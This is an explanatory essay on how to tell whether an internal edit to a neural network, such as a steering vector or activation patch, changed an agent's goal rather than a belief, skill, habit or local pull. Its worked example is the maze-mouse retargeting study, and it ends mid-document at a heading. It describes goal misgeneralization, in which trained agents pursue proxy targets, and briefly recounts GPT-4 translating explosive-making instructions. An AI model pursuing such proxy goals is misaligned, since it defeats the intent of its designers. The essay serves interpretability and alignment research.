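# How to test whether an internal edit changed an AI system's goal

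## What an internal edit is, and the maze experiment that raised the question

An internal edit is a deliberate change to a trained neural network's activations or weights, made without changing its input. Researchers make these edits to learn how a network works and sometimes to control it. An edited system sometimes behaves as if it had a different goal. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that moves a simulated mouse through mazes. When they changed a single number inside the network, the mouse often ignored the cheese and went to a spot they had picked.

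The edit may have given the mouse a new goal, or it may have changed only a single behaviour, a belief or a skill. One walk through one maze can look the same either way. The maze experiment is small and, by the standards of the field, old, but it is a good place to start because a reader can picture everything in it.

### Weights, activations and the ways to edit them

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition, and passes a new list to the next layer. Numbers called weights determine how each layer combines its inputs. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes its intermediate results, called activations, anew for each input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

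A neural network can be compared to a spreadsheet in which the weights are the formulas and the activations are the values in the intermediate cells. Editing an activation is like typing over one of those values while the sheet recalculates, and editing a weight is like rewriting a formula.

Much recent work uses steering vectors. The activations at one layer form a list, which one can treat as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A steering vector is a direction in that space, and the researcher adds some multiple of it to the activations while the network runs:

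$$a' = a + \alpha v$$

Here *a* is the original list of activations, *v* is the steering vector and α is the dose, which sets the strength of the edit. A negative α subtracts the vector. Researchers often obtain *v* by running the network on two inputs that differ in one respect and subtracting one set of activations from the other.

A simpler edit overwrites one activation with a value chosen by hand. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) traces this method to the "sentiment neuron" of 2017, a single unit in a text-generating network. Researchers pushed the text towards the sentiment they wanted by holding that unit at a fixed value.

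The replacement value can also come from the network itself. In activation patching, researchers record activations during one forward pass and substitute them into another. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that the substitution can cover a whole layer or a single neuron. The method is appealing because the network produces the substituted values on some input, though it may never produce them alongside the activations that now surround them.

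Ablation removes information by replacing a component's activations with zeros, or with their average over a set of inputs, to see what stops working. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) rates the average as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) also counts replacing activations with those from another input as ablation, and calls it interchange ablation.

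All of these edits last only as long as someone keeps intervening in the forward pass, which is why *SALVE* (2025) describes steering and patching as temporary. A weight edit stays in the network. Two well-known methods, ROME and MEMIT, change weights to correct particular facts a language model has learned. Another, task arithmetic, subtracts a model's original weights from its weights after extra training, then adds or subtracts the difference as a unit. The two kinds of edit can overlap, because adding the same steering vector on every forward pass has the same effect as building a constant into the layer, and that constant is an ordinary weight.

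### Goal misgeneralization

The maze network had already gone wrong before anyone edited it. It was trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the training process adjusts its weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The designers choose the reward but have no direct control over what the agent will pursue once its surroundings change.

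Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably while appearing to optimize a different reward from the one it trained on. Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard demonstration in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on a video game, CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, usually without the coin. Its skills carried over to the new levels, but the goal of collecting coins did not, if the agent ever had that goal.

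"Appearing to optimize" needs some content, or any failure would qualify. Langosco and colleagues borrowed a distinction between agents, whose behaviour aims at some reward, and devices, which just follow a rule. Given a recorded path τ through the environment, one asks how probable that path would be if a goal-directed policy had produced it, averaged over possible rewards, and how probable if an unoptimized policy had. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward together with

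$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

on average over the paths the agent takes.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the concept beyond reinforcement learning and added a condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which is a failure of capability. The agent's goal failed when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, because it still moved skilfully around the course but followed the partner and collected repeated penalties.

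Neither definition refers to the network's internals. Shah and colleagues state that theirs requires no internal representation of a goal and no "desire" to pursue it. A goal in this sense is a description that fits what the system does in a given setting. Someone who tries to change a goal with an internal edit is also betting that something inside the network corresponds to that description, and that changing it will change what the system does.

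Recent work suggests that the description holds up fairly well, at least in toy settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one object, or first one object and then another, and then tested them on pairs of objects they had not encountered together. For each agent, they fitted a single score per object. In about 90% of unseen pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often, although training had not required such consistency. They also found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. An agent can evidently keep an old goal alongside a new one, so an edit that appears to replace one with the other may not have removed the old goal.

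### The mouse, the cheese and the corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained fifteen maze-solving networks, which differed in where the cheese could appear during training: always in the top-right square for the first, anywhere in the top-right 2×2 block for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues focused their study on the 5×5 network. It has 3.5 million weights and fifteen convolutional layers, which scan an image in small patches and so roughly preserve its layout. At every step, the network receives a picture of the whole maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions (up, down, left, right, stay put). It has no memory. The mazes contain no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares.

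When the cheese could appear anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right region where the cheese used to be. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes that contain a decision square, the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome correctly 82.4% of the time using the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Straight-line distance is an odd predictor because the mouse cannot walk through walls, so a mouse that cared only about getting to the cheese quickly would have no use for it.

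Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursues several goals, and that circumstances determine which one it follows. That seems reasonable, though predictions based on the three distances are still wrong for more than one maze in six, and in some mazes the mouse settled in neither place. On this reading, the network had no single goal for an edit to replace.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

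About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of numbers, which makes 32,768 activations in all, and a position in the grid corresponds roughly to a position in the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through the channels by eye and found eleven in which high values follow the cheese when the cheese moves. (A later maze agent with several targets, described in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, turned out to reuse the same channels for different objects.)

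A channel can track the cheese's position without affecting where the mouse goes. To check whether the eleven channels affect the mouse's movement, the researchers used activation patching, which they call resampling. They recorded the channels' values on a second maze and substituted them while the network ran on the first. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's position, values from a maze with the cheese in the same place should not affect where the mouse goes, while values from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should redirect it.

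Across 200 mazes, substitution from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The gap is large, but if the pure version of the hypothesis were true, the second figure should be close to zero.

A finer measurement on thirty mazes points the same way. It records how much the action probabilities shift on average over all the open squares:

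| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, picked at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters for the cheese-tracking channels and not for the random ones. Yet changing the cheese-tracking channels disturbs behaviour more than changing the random ones, even when the cheese has not moved. Mini and colleagues suspect that they favoured influential channels when picking them by eye. They also concede that the channels probably carry a little information about something besides the cheese.

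### Setting one activation by hand

If high values in these channels mark the cheese, a false mark might attract the mouse. In channel 55, one of the eleven, Mini and colleagues set a single activation to +5.5 at a chosen grid position and let the rest of the forward pass run as usual. The mouse often headed for the corresponding part of the maze, even when that meant passing the real cheese. This is an example of retargeting, in which a system pursues a new target, here a location, with its skills apparently intact. The channel normally marks the cheese with values of around 0.6, so the false mark was about nine times as strong as a real one. The researchers chose that strength by trying a range of values on one maze.

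To measure how well this works, they needed a score that would not punish distant targets merely for being distant. They used the normalized path probability. Take the direct path from the starting square to the target, note the probability that the network gives to the correct move at each step, and take the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

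where *t* is the number of steps and π(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*) is the probability of the correct move *aᵢ* on square *sᵢ*. If every correct move has probability 0.9, the score is 0.9 whether the path is five steps long or fifty.

On 13×13 mazes, with each open square used as the target in turn, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, each at the smaller value of +1.0.

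These numbers are better suited to comparing one edit with another than to measuring how often either succeeds. Suppose a path has ten steps, and the mouse makes nine of the correct moves with probability 0.99 but takes the correct turn at the one fork with probability 0.01. It will almost never walk that path directly, yet the score is still about 0.63. The researchers also removed the cheese from the maze for these runs to reduce noise, so the edit had to compete with the pull of the corner but not with real cheese.

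When Mini and colleagues put actual cheese on the target square and left the network unedited, the mouse was more likely to go there than under either edit. They infer that the network also tracks cheese outside the eleven channels, in ways they did not find.

Some targets were also much harder to reach than others. The mouse starts at the bottom left and habitually heads to the top-right corner. With an edit to seven of the channels, the average score was about 0.9 for targets on that route, but it fell below 0.3 for targets 25 steps off it and levelled off at around 0.2 farther out. Part of this drop is not due to the edit, since the unedited mouse rarely visits those squares either, and the edit raised the average score at every distance. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, was asked in the comments on the team's earlier blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy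 network*, how often the method could send the mouse to the far corners of the largest mazes. He guessed about 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. The edit seems to have added a new pull alongside the original one rather than replaced one destination with another.

### Two vectors that each work in one direction

The team also built two steering vectors for the same layer. One of them, the cheese vector, is the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations for the same maze without it, with the mouse on its starting square in both cases. The researchers applied this fixed vector wherever the mouse went. Subtracting it lowered the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. Adding it had no noticeable effect.

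A vector that controlled how strongly the mouse sought cheese would not behave this way. The mouse already favoured the cheese in most of these mazes, which limited any increase, but a median of 0.81 left some room. The researchers' best explanation is that subtracting the vector hides the cheese from the rest of the network, whereas adding it only marks cheese the network has already detected. In support of this, a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. Also, in several mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector led to the same behaviour as removing the cheese.

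The team computed the top-right vector by opening a path to the extreme top-right corner of a maze and subtracting the activations for the original maze from those for the altered one. This vector showed the opposite pattern. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Turner, who came up with the vector, wrote of the asymmetry, "I wish I knew why." The effect also varied strangely with the vector's strength. In one maze, half the vector had a minor effect and the whole vector a strong one, but five times the vector added little, and at twenty times the mouse's choices became incoherent. The vector often worked in other mazes, but one taken from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one.

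The two edits work together. When Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner. They had expected the vectors to interfere with each other and said they were surprised.

### What the edit changed

Mini and colleagues describe the eleven channels as part of a goal representation that they could retarget. A commenter on the blog post objected that channel 55 might merely encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. It is also unclear what happens to the false mark in later layers. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 follow-up on the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer correspond to a direction of movement, and that they often indicated the way to the corner when the cheese was outside the old training region. The edit therefore changes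 one of several influences on the network's choice of direction, well before the network has made that choice.

A successful edit also doesn't have to work the way the network normally does. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in two language models in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. The steering vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical change in activations when the model switches from one answer to the other by itself. When scaled down to the size of that change, they did very little. Setting an activation to 5.5 where the network normally produces 0.6 may also work in a way the network normally doesn't.

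Mini and colleagues measured where the mouse went in mazes with a single direct path to every square. In the scored runs, there was no cheese for the mouse to pass up on the way to the marked spot. A mouse that had come to pursue that spot would walk there, but so might one that was still after cheese or had merely become more inclined to turn left at a certain fork, so the study doesn't establish whether the agent's goal changed.

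## What it means for the goal, and not a belief, a skill or a habit, to have changed

When testing an edit, a system's goal is whatever explains its choices across a wide range of possible situations, including ones it never meets. A person who wants coffee goes to the kitchen, or to a café if the kitchen has none. A single trip to the kitchen would fit many other goals. An agent with a new goal should therefore behave differently in more situations than the one where it was observed.

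An agent starts at S in a small open grid with a gem at G. In the first grid below, it walks up twice and right twice, then stops.

```
First grid      Second grid

.  .  G         S  .  .
.  .  .         .  .  .
S  .  .         G  .  .
```

At least three goals fit that walk, and the second grid separates them:

| What the agent is after | Where it stops in the first grid | Where it stops in the second grid |
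|---|---|---|
| The gem | Top right | Bottom left |
| The top-right corner | Top right | Top right |
| The square farthest from its start | Top right | Bottom right |

The goals differed before anyone built the second grid, because the agent would already have behaved differently there.

The walk also fits a rule with no destination. An agent that always goes "up, up, right, right", and stays put when it hits the edge, ends in the top-right square of both grids, so these grids can't distinguish the rule from the goal of reaching the corner. A wall on the top-middle square of the first grid would distinguish them, because an agent heading for the corner would go round it, while one following the rule would get stuck in the top-left square.

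Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how much an observer can learn by choosing environments in this way when inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Some ambiguity always remains. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states produce the same behaviour as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and an agent that gets the same reward everywhere might do anything. The rest of the ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent takes the shortest path to a square x, and an observer can't tell whether it also values a square y along the way. Moving the walls shows that it does, and another layout shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

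If the experimenter can build any environment, the number of experiments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and the worst. Then, for each remaining state, the agent chooses between having that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. The odds at which the agent switches give the state's value. All of this assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is a strong assumption for a newly edited network.

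### Intention and goal-directedness as formulas

According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been certain to produce the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

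In symbols, an agent following policy π intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\big[\,U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as under } \pi \text{ in the circumstances } W\,\big]$$

Here *U* is the agent's utility. The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy, and the right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative if *Y* came about regardless. *Y* and *W* must be as small as possible, since otherwise Alice's car could be included with the money.

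Both expectations are based on the agent's own beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues give the example of Louis, who is on his way to kill his uncle when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death. By the same reasoning, a mouse that walks to an empty square because it believes cheese is there intends to get cheese and has no interest in the square itself.

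An observer usually doesn't know the agent's utility or beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the observer fixes the outcome from outside and checks whether the agent changes what it does. The two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every such intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

They apply this definition to CoinRun, the video game in which Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned to run to the end of the level. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of this agent, it kept running to the end, so by this definition it had not intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places did change its route in the same situation, so it had intended to get the coin. Strictly, the definition requires testing every combination of outcomes that includes getting the coin, which isn't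 feasible, so the experiment shows only that the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for the first agent's behaviour.

A goal can also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict an agent's decisions by supposing that it pursues a utility *U* than by guessing at random:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \text{inputs}) - \log \frac{1}{n_D}\right)\right]$$

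The sum runs over the agent's decisions *D*, each with *n* options. The candidates π′ are models of an agent pursuing *U* at different levels of competence, and each acts as randomly as its level allows. The score comes from the candidate that best predicts the agent's decisions. Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse heads towards it 80% of the time. The best candidate also does so 80% of the time. It gives the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50, against −0.69 for a coin flip, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as predictable from where the cheese is.

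One could compute this score for the old and new targets before and after an edit. If the score for the new target rises, that target now predicts the agent's actions better. But the score would also rise if the agent had merely mistaken the new target for the old one, or if the new target were a step towards something else. MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent scores at least as high for an intermediate step as for the end it leads to, provided that all the agent's influence on the end passes through that step. The score also covers only the situations the agent gets into, so two nearly identical agents that differ in their first move may end up in different situations and receive very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave that to future work.

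### What else an edit could have changed

If a goal explains an agent's choices only together with what the agent believes and can do, an edit can change those choices without changing the goal.

The edit may have changed a belief or a perception, so that the agent pursues what it always pursued but is wrong about where it is. The agent should then treat the new spot as it would have treated the old target. It would ignore the spot in the same situations, and better information would cancel the effect. An agent with a new goal would keep going to the spot even with a perfectly accurate map.

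A model's mistaken picture of its surroundings seems to explain a good deal of its odd behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through grids written as text. They trained a small separate network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then worked out the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these would match by chance, and the network labelled only about 70% of the squares correctly. Still, an observer who assumed the model had an accurate picture of the grid might have blamed many of these moves on its goal.

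The edit may have broken a skill the agent needed to reach its old target. A mouse that can no longer follow long corridors will miss distant cheese and end up somewhere else, perhaps in the same place every time. It will still take cheese placed two steps away, whereas a mouse that has stopped pursuing cheese will not go after it. A lost skill should also affect other tasks that depend on it. It explains missing an old target much better than it explains reaching a new one by a winding route.

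The edit may have created a **local pull**, making one action or direction more likely whatever it leads to. The agent that always goes "up, up, right, right" is an extreme case, and a wall in its path is enough to reveal it. The pull can also come from an object. In another experiment, Arghal and colleagues put a key in a grid that had no door for it to unlock. The model reached the exit in 98.9% of runs and picked up the key in 17%. It made few wrong moves, but three quarters of them went towards the key. When the key lay on one of two equally short routes, the model picked it up in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Whatever the cause, the key influenced the model's route much more when collecting it took no extra steps, and it hardly affected whether the model reached the exit. If an edit produced a pull like this, it could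 look like a new goal in any test where following it took no extra steps.

An edit may change how a model reads its task or role, and not its goal. Language models take many of their goals from the prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get the user to say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It dropped the hints if the user had already suggested a banana, but not if the user had suggested an apple. By their definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say the word, but one sentence of instructions had created that intention and another could presumably have removed it. Steering a model's activations may work like adding such a sentence. The model would then still be following instructions, only different ones, and clearly restating the real task should restore the old behaviour. A model with a changed goal would understand the task just as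 well but still favour the new target wherever it had a choice.

In one case from the same paper, this explanation is a problem for the definition itself. GPT-4 translated a French text containing instructions for making the explosive C-4. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. GPT-4 changed its behaviour once the outcome was certain, so by the behavioural definition it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It seems far more likely that the extra sentence made GPT-4 notice what it was translating. When an intervention changes how a system interprets its situation, the resulting change in behaviour is weak evidence about the system's goal.

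The remaining case is habit, which psychologists have their own test for. The dispute over the maze edit is about belief, so it is worth settling first.

### The belief objection to the maze edit

The reader who objected to the maze study argued that when the cheese moves, what should change inside the mouse is its belief about where the cheese is. Channel 55 changes when the cheese moves, so it looks like a belief.

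One of the researchers replied that changing where the agent "thinks" the cheese is already counts as retargeting its motivation. On this view, "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the network's computation that draws the mouse towards a particular place, which is where the cheese is if there is any. Any motivation, when examined closely, will consist of steps that don't look like motivation. The team also thought that different cheese-tracking channels fed slightly different cheese-seeking computations under different conditions.

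The objector accepted that motivations must reduce to simpler parts, but doubted that editing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent. The objector argued, and the researcher agreed, that if an agent makes complicated plans, changing one belief does not reliably produce the general kind of behaviour one wants.

The dispute is partly about words, but the two accounts also lead to different predictions, so it matters which is right. Adding cheese to the image the network receives would also send the mouse somewhere new, and nobody would say that this changed the mouse's goal. The question is whether the edit has any different effect on behaviour from adding cheese to the image.

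Some evidence suggests that editing the mouse's cheese-tracking channels doesn't change its goal. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values in those channels with values from mazes that had cheese in the bottom right, the mouse in most cases went to the top right instead. An unedited mouse often does the same when the cheese is far from where it was in training. So the edited mouse behaved as if it believed the cheese was far away and didn't go after it. If the edit had made the bottom right its goal, the mouse should have tried to get there.

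Subtracting the cheese vector also doesn't show that the goal changed, because it often seems to stop the mouse from seeing the cheese. The mouse can still have the goal of reaching cheese when it can't see any.

However, the mouse with the edited channel sometimes walked past real cheese to reach the marked spot. That would be odd if it only saw a second piece of cheese, but the mark was far stronger than the one real cheese produces, and might have registered as something more attractive than ordinary cheese. The usual test, letting the mouse find out that the spot is empty and seeing whether it loses interest, doesn't work here because the network has no memory and the edit puts the false mark back at every step.

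The edit to channel 55 seems better described as changing the mouse's belief about where the cheese is than as changing its goal, though a network this simple may not store beliefs and goals separately. If it doesn't, saying that the edit changed a belief would only mean that the mouse now treats the new spot as it would have if the cheese were there.

### Outcome devaluation, the test for habit

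A habit is a response that a situation triggers directly. Its outcome may have built the habit, but that outcome no longer helps produce the response. An agent that turns right at a fork because turning right used to be rewarded has a habit, and its behavior can look exactly like that of an agent that turns right to get something.

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated goals from habits in rats with a procedure called outcome devaluation. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams. He trained rats to press a lever for food, then gave them the food together with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they had an aversion to the food. He then returned them to the lever and counted their presses without giving them any food. A rat that presses the lever to get the food should now press less. If the sight of the lever triggers the pressing,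 the rat should press as often as before. Rats with moderate training pressed less.

The final step must withhold the food. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains that an animal that received the food could learn afresh from it. Even an animal that had started with a pure habit might then press less, because pressing had just had an unpleasant result. Without the food, the animal can only combine its existing knowledge that the lever produces this food with its existing knowledge that this food is now bad.

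Researchers still use the procedure. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes feeding each mouse for 45 minutes before the test, on one day with the flavour it had earned by pressing a lever and on another with a different flavour. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned than after filling up on the other one. Each mouse ate before both tests, so a general lack of appetite can't explain the difference.

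The usual account is that long training turns goal-directed actions into habits, and *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* lists overtraining as one way to produce habits. But the evidence is mixed. *Expected Value of Control* points to many studies in which animals or people stayed sensitive to the outcome even after extensive training. A failure to find this sensitivity can also be an artefact, because an animal that still somewhat likes the food after devaluation has no reason to stop pressing. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the devaluation is too weak, goal-directed actions look like habits.

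*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test called contingency degradation. The experimenter leaves the food as attractive as before but starts delivering it whether or not the animal presses the lever. An animal that was pressing to get the food now presses less. This is close to the behavioural test that Ward and colleagues propose, in which one guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent still acts to bring it about.

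Devaluation would be a demanding test for an edited network. The experimenter would have to make the new target worthless without any practice on the route to it, check that the network had registered the change, and then see whether it still went there. With a language model, the prompt could simply state that the target no longer counts, though the model might treat this as an instruction rather than as information about the target's value. The maze network cannot learn that cheese has become worthless, because its weights are fixed and it has no memory. Retraining it with worthless cheese would change the responses being tested. By the psychologists' standard, one could argue that everything this network does is habit, even though it can handle mazes it has never seen.

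### How far behaviour alone can settle the matter

Amin and Singh's encouraging result depends on the agent being competent and understanding its environment. Each rival explanation is a reason to doubt one of these conditions, and later results show what happens when the conditions fail.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption of competence. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy with whatever skill and biases the agent has:

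$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the agent's policy, π. For any reward, some planner produces π, since a planner can ignore its reward and always output π. The agent may also be perfectly greedy, with a reward for doing exactly what it does, or perfectly perverse, choosing exactly the actions its reward penalizes. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the same constructions work in all of them.

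Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such explanations are among the simplest available, if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. They also argue that any sensible explanation has a rival of similar complexity with exactly the opposite reward. Choosing between them requires assumptions about the planner or the reward that we can't get from observation.

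The theorem is about inferring a reward from a policy alone. Someone testing an edit also has the network from before the edit. If the edit didn't change the planner, a new policy must come from a new reward or a new belief. Evidence that the network kept its skills supports the assumption that the planner is unchanged, but can't prove it.

Competence and rationality are not enough either. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that maximizes a known utility and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training. The example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the disease. The question is which treatment it would choose if a second drug held the patients' blood pressure at a fixed level. Two internal models match all the training data exactly, but one favours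 the first treatment and the other favours the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the AI's preference for one treatment over the other could lie anywhere between −0.4 and 0.8, so the training data narrow the range but don't determine which treatment it would choose.

Bellot and colleagues then let the AI pursue a proxy, its own notion of health, instead of the health marker that the observer records. If the proxy agrees with the marker at least 90% of the time when the marker indicates health, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing is known about how the two are related, the range covers the whole scale, and behaviour in training can't be used to predict what the AI would choose for the new patients.

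After ordinary training, researchers can at least expect the agent's proxy goal to be related to the reward, because otherwise the agent would have done badly in training. But no training process has rewarded the agent for pursuing a goal that comes from an edit. A researcher who names the new goal after the intended target is therefore guessing until the agent has made choices that other goals would not explain.

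## Why success on one behaviour does not show a changed goal

A researcher who believes that an edit changed a system's goal usually has an argument like this:

1. The edit changed a part of the network that represents the goal.
2. After the edit, the system did what a system with the new goal would do.
3. So the system now has the new goal.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if both premises are true, since a false belief about the cheese could also send the maze mouse to the marked spot. How much its walk should count depends on how strongly each explanation predicts it. In Bayes' rule, with *G* for a changed goal, *R* for a rival explanation and *B* for the behaviour:

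$$\frac{P(G \mid B)}{P(R \mid B)} = \frac{P(B \mid G)}{P(B \mid R)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}$$

If a new goal and a false belief would each send the mouse to the spot nine times in ten, the middle fraction is 1, and seeing the mouse go there doesn't change the odds, even if it happens a hundred times. A behaviour with a probability of 0.9 under the new goal and 0.1 under the false belief would multiply the odds by nine. Tuning weakens the evidence further unless the researcher then tests the edit on separate data, because someone who tries many layers and doses until the behaviour appears will probably get it whether or not the goal changes.

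The first premise often has little independent support. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a place in the network that seems responsible for a behaviour, record its activations on some inputs and edit them. If the behaviour changes as expected, they count this as evidence that they picked the right place. The edit's success then has to support both premises.

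### Rats that ate, drank and gnawed

Neuroscientists faced the same problem in the 1960s. They could make a well-fed rat eat by passing a weak electric current through its lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. The current seemed to make the rat hungry, and eating was not the only evidence. Coons, Levak and Miller (1965), in *Lateral Hypothalamus*, found that the current also motivated rats to learn to press a bar for food, and that they pressed only a bar that delivered it. Wise (1968), in *Organization of Eating and Drinking Sites in the Lateral Hypothalamus*, cites a report that thirsty rats would leave a water tube to eat when the current came on.

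In 1968, Valenstein, Cox and Kakolewski put rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus in a cage with food, water and wooden wedges, and raised the current until each rat reliably ate, drank or gnawed. They then took away whatever the rat had chosen and continued the stimulation overnight. A rat that had eaten was left with only water and wood, and after a few nights the same current through the same electrode made it drink or gnaw. When the food came back, the rat was about as likely to continue its new behaviour as to eat. In *Reexamination of the role of the hypothalamus in motivation* (1970), they argued that the hypothalamus is much less specialized than most researchers assumed, and that the stimulated animals differed from naturally hungry or thirsty ones.

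This is hard to explain if the current simply made the rat hungry, since wood does not relieve hunger. Valenstein and his colleagues seemed to conclude that experience can change which drive a group of brain cells serves.

Wise suggested instead that the current might activate several fixed systems at once, and that on the first day it might be strong enough to trigger eating but slightly too weak to trigger drinking. He measured the lowest current that triggered each behaviour and found that it fell over the first ten days in every rat, in one case by 47 microamps. A current that at first produced only eating could therefore produce drinking a week later without any rewiring. The rat might simply have learned where the water spout was.

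Wise then tested each behaviour separately, with only food, only water or only wood in the box, and raised the current if nothing happened. Of the 24 electrode sites that produced any of the three behaviours, 23 produced at least two before any overnight stimulation. Five nights of stimulation added a missing behaviour at only two of the nine sites that lacked one.

Later experiments mostly support Wise's view. Devor, Wise and colleagues studied 17 rats that both ate and drank when stimulated (*Physiological control of hypothalamically elicited feeding and drinking*). Food reduced only the eating, and water reduced only the drinking, which a general urge to chew and swallow would not explain. Gigante, Benaliouad and colleagues (2016) used light to activate a single pathway, whereas an electric current activates many kinds of fibre near the electrode (*Optogenetic Activation of a Lateral Hypothalamic-Ventral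 Tegmental Drive-Reward Pathway*). Nine rats that ate under this stimulation never drank when given water instead of food. When there was cardboard among the food, stimulated rats sometimes picked it up, but only to move it aside and eat.

So the current probably caused something like real hunger, along with other effects. Researchers could not have known this just from seeing the rats eat. They also needed tests with other objects, other currents and recently fed animals.

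In other cases, the movements of eating and drinking are misleading. *An amygdalopontine pathway promotes motor programs of ingestion* (2025) describes mice that made eating movements when researchers stimulated that pathway. Even after fasting, they ate almost none of their food and appeared to be eating their bedding. In *Lateral Hypothalamic GABAergic Neurons Encode and Potentiate Sucrose's Palatability* (2021), stimulated mice licked an empty spout if it was the nearest object. A researcher who recorded only chewing or licking could easily have concluded that these animals were hungry or thirsty.

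An edit to a network may change several things at once, especially if it is much larger than the network's natural activations. A test that gives the system only one thing to pursue will reveal at most one of those changes.

### Editing a fact where it isn't stored

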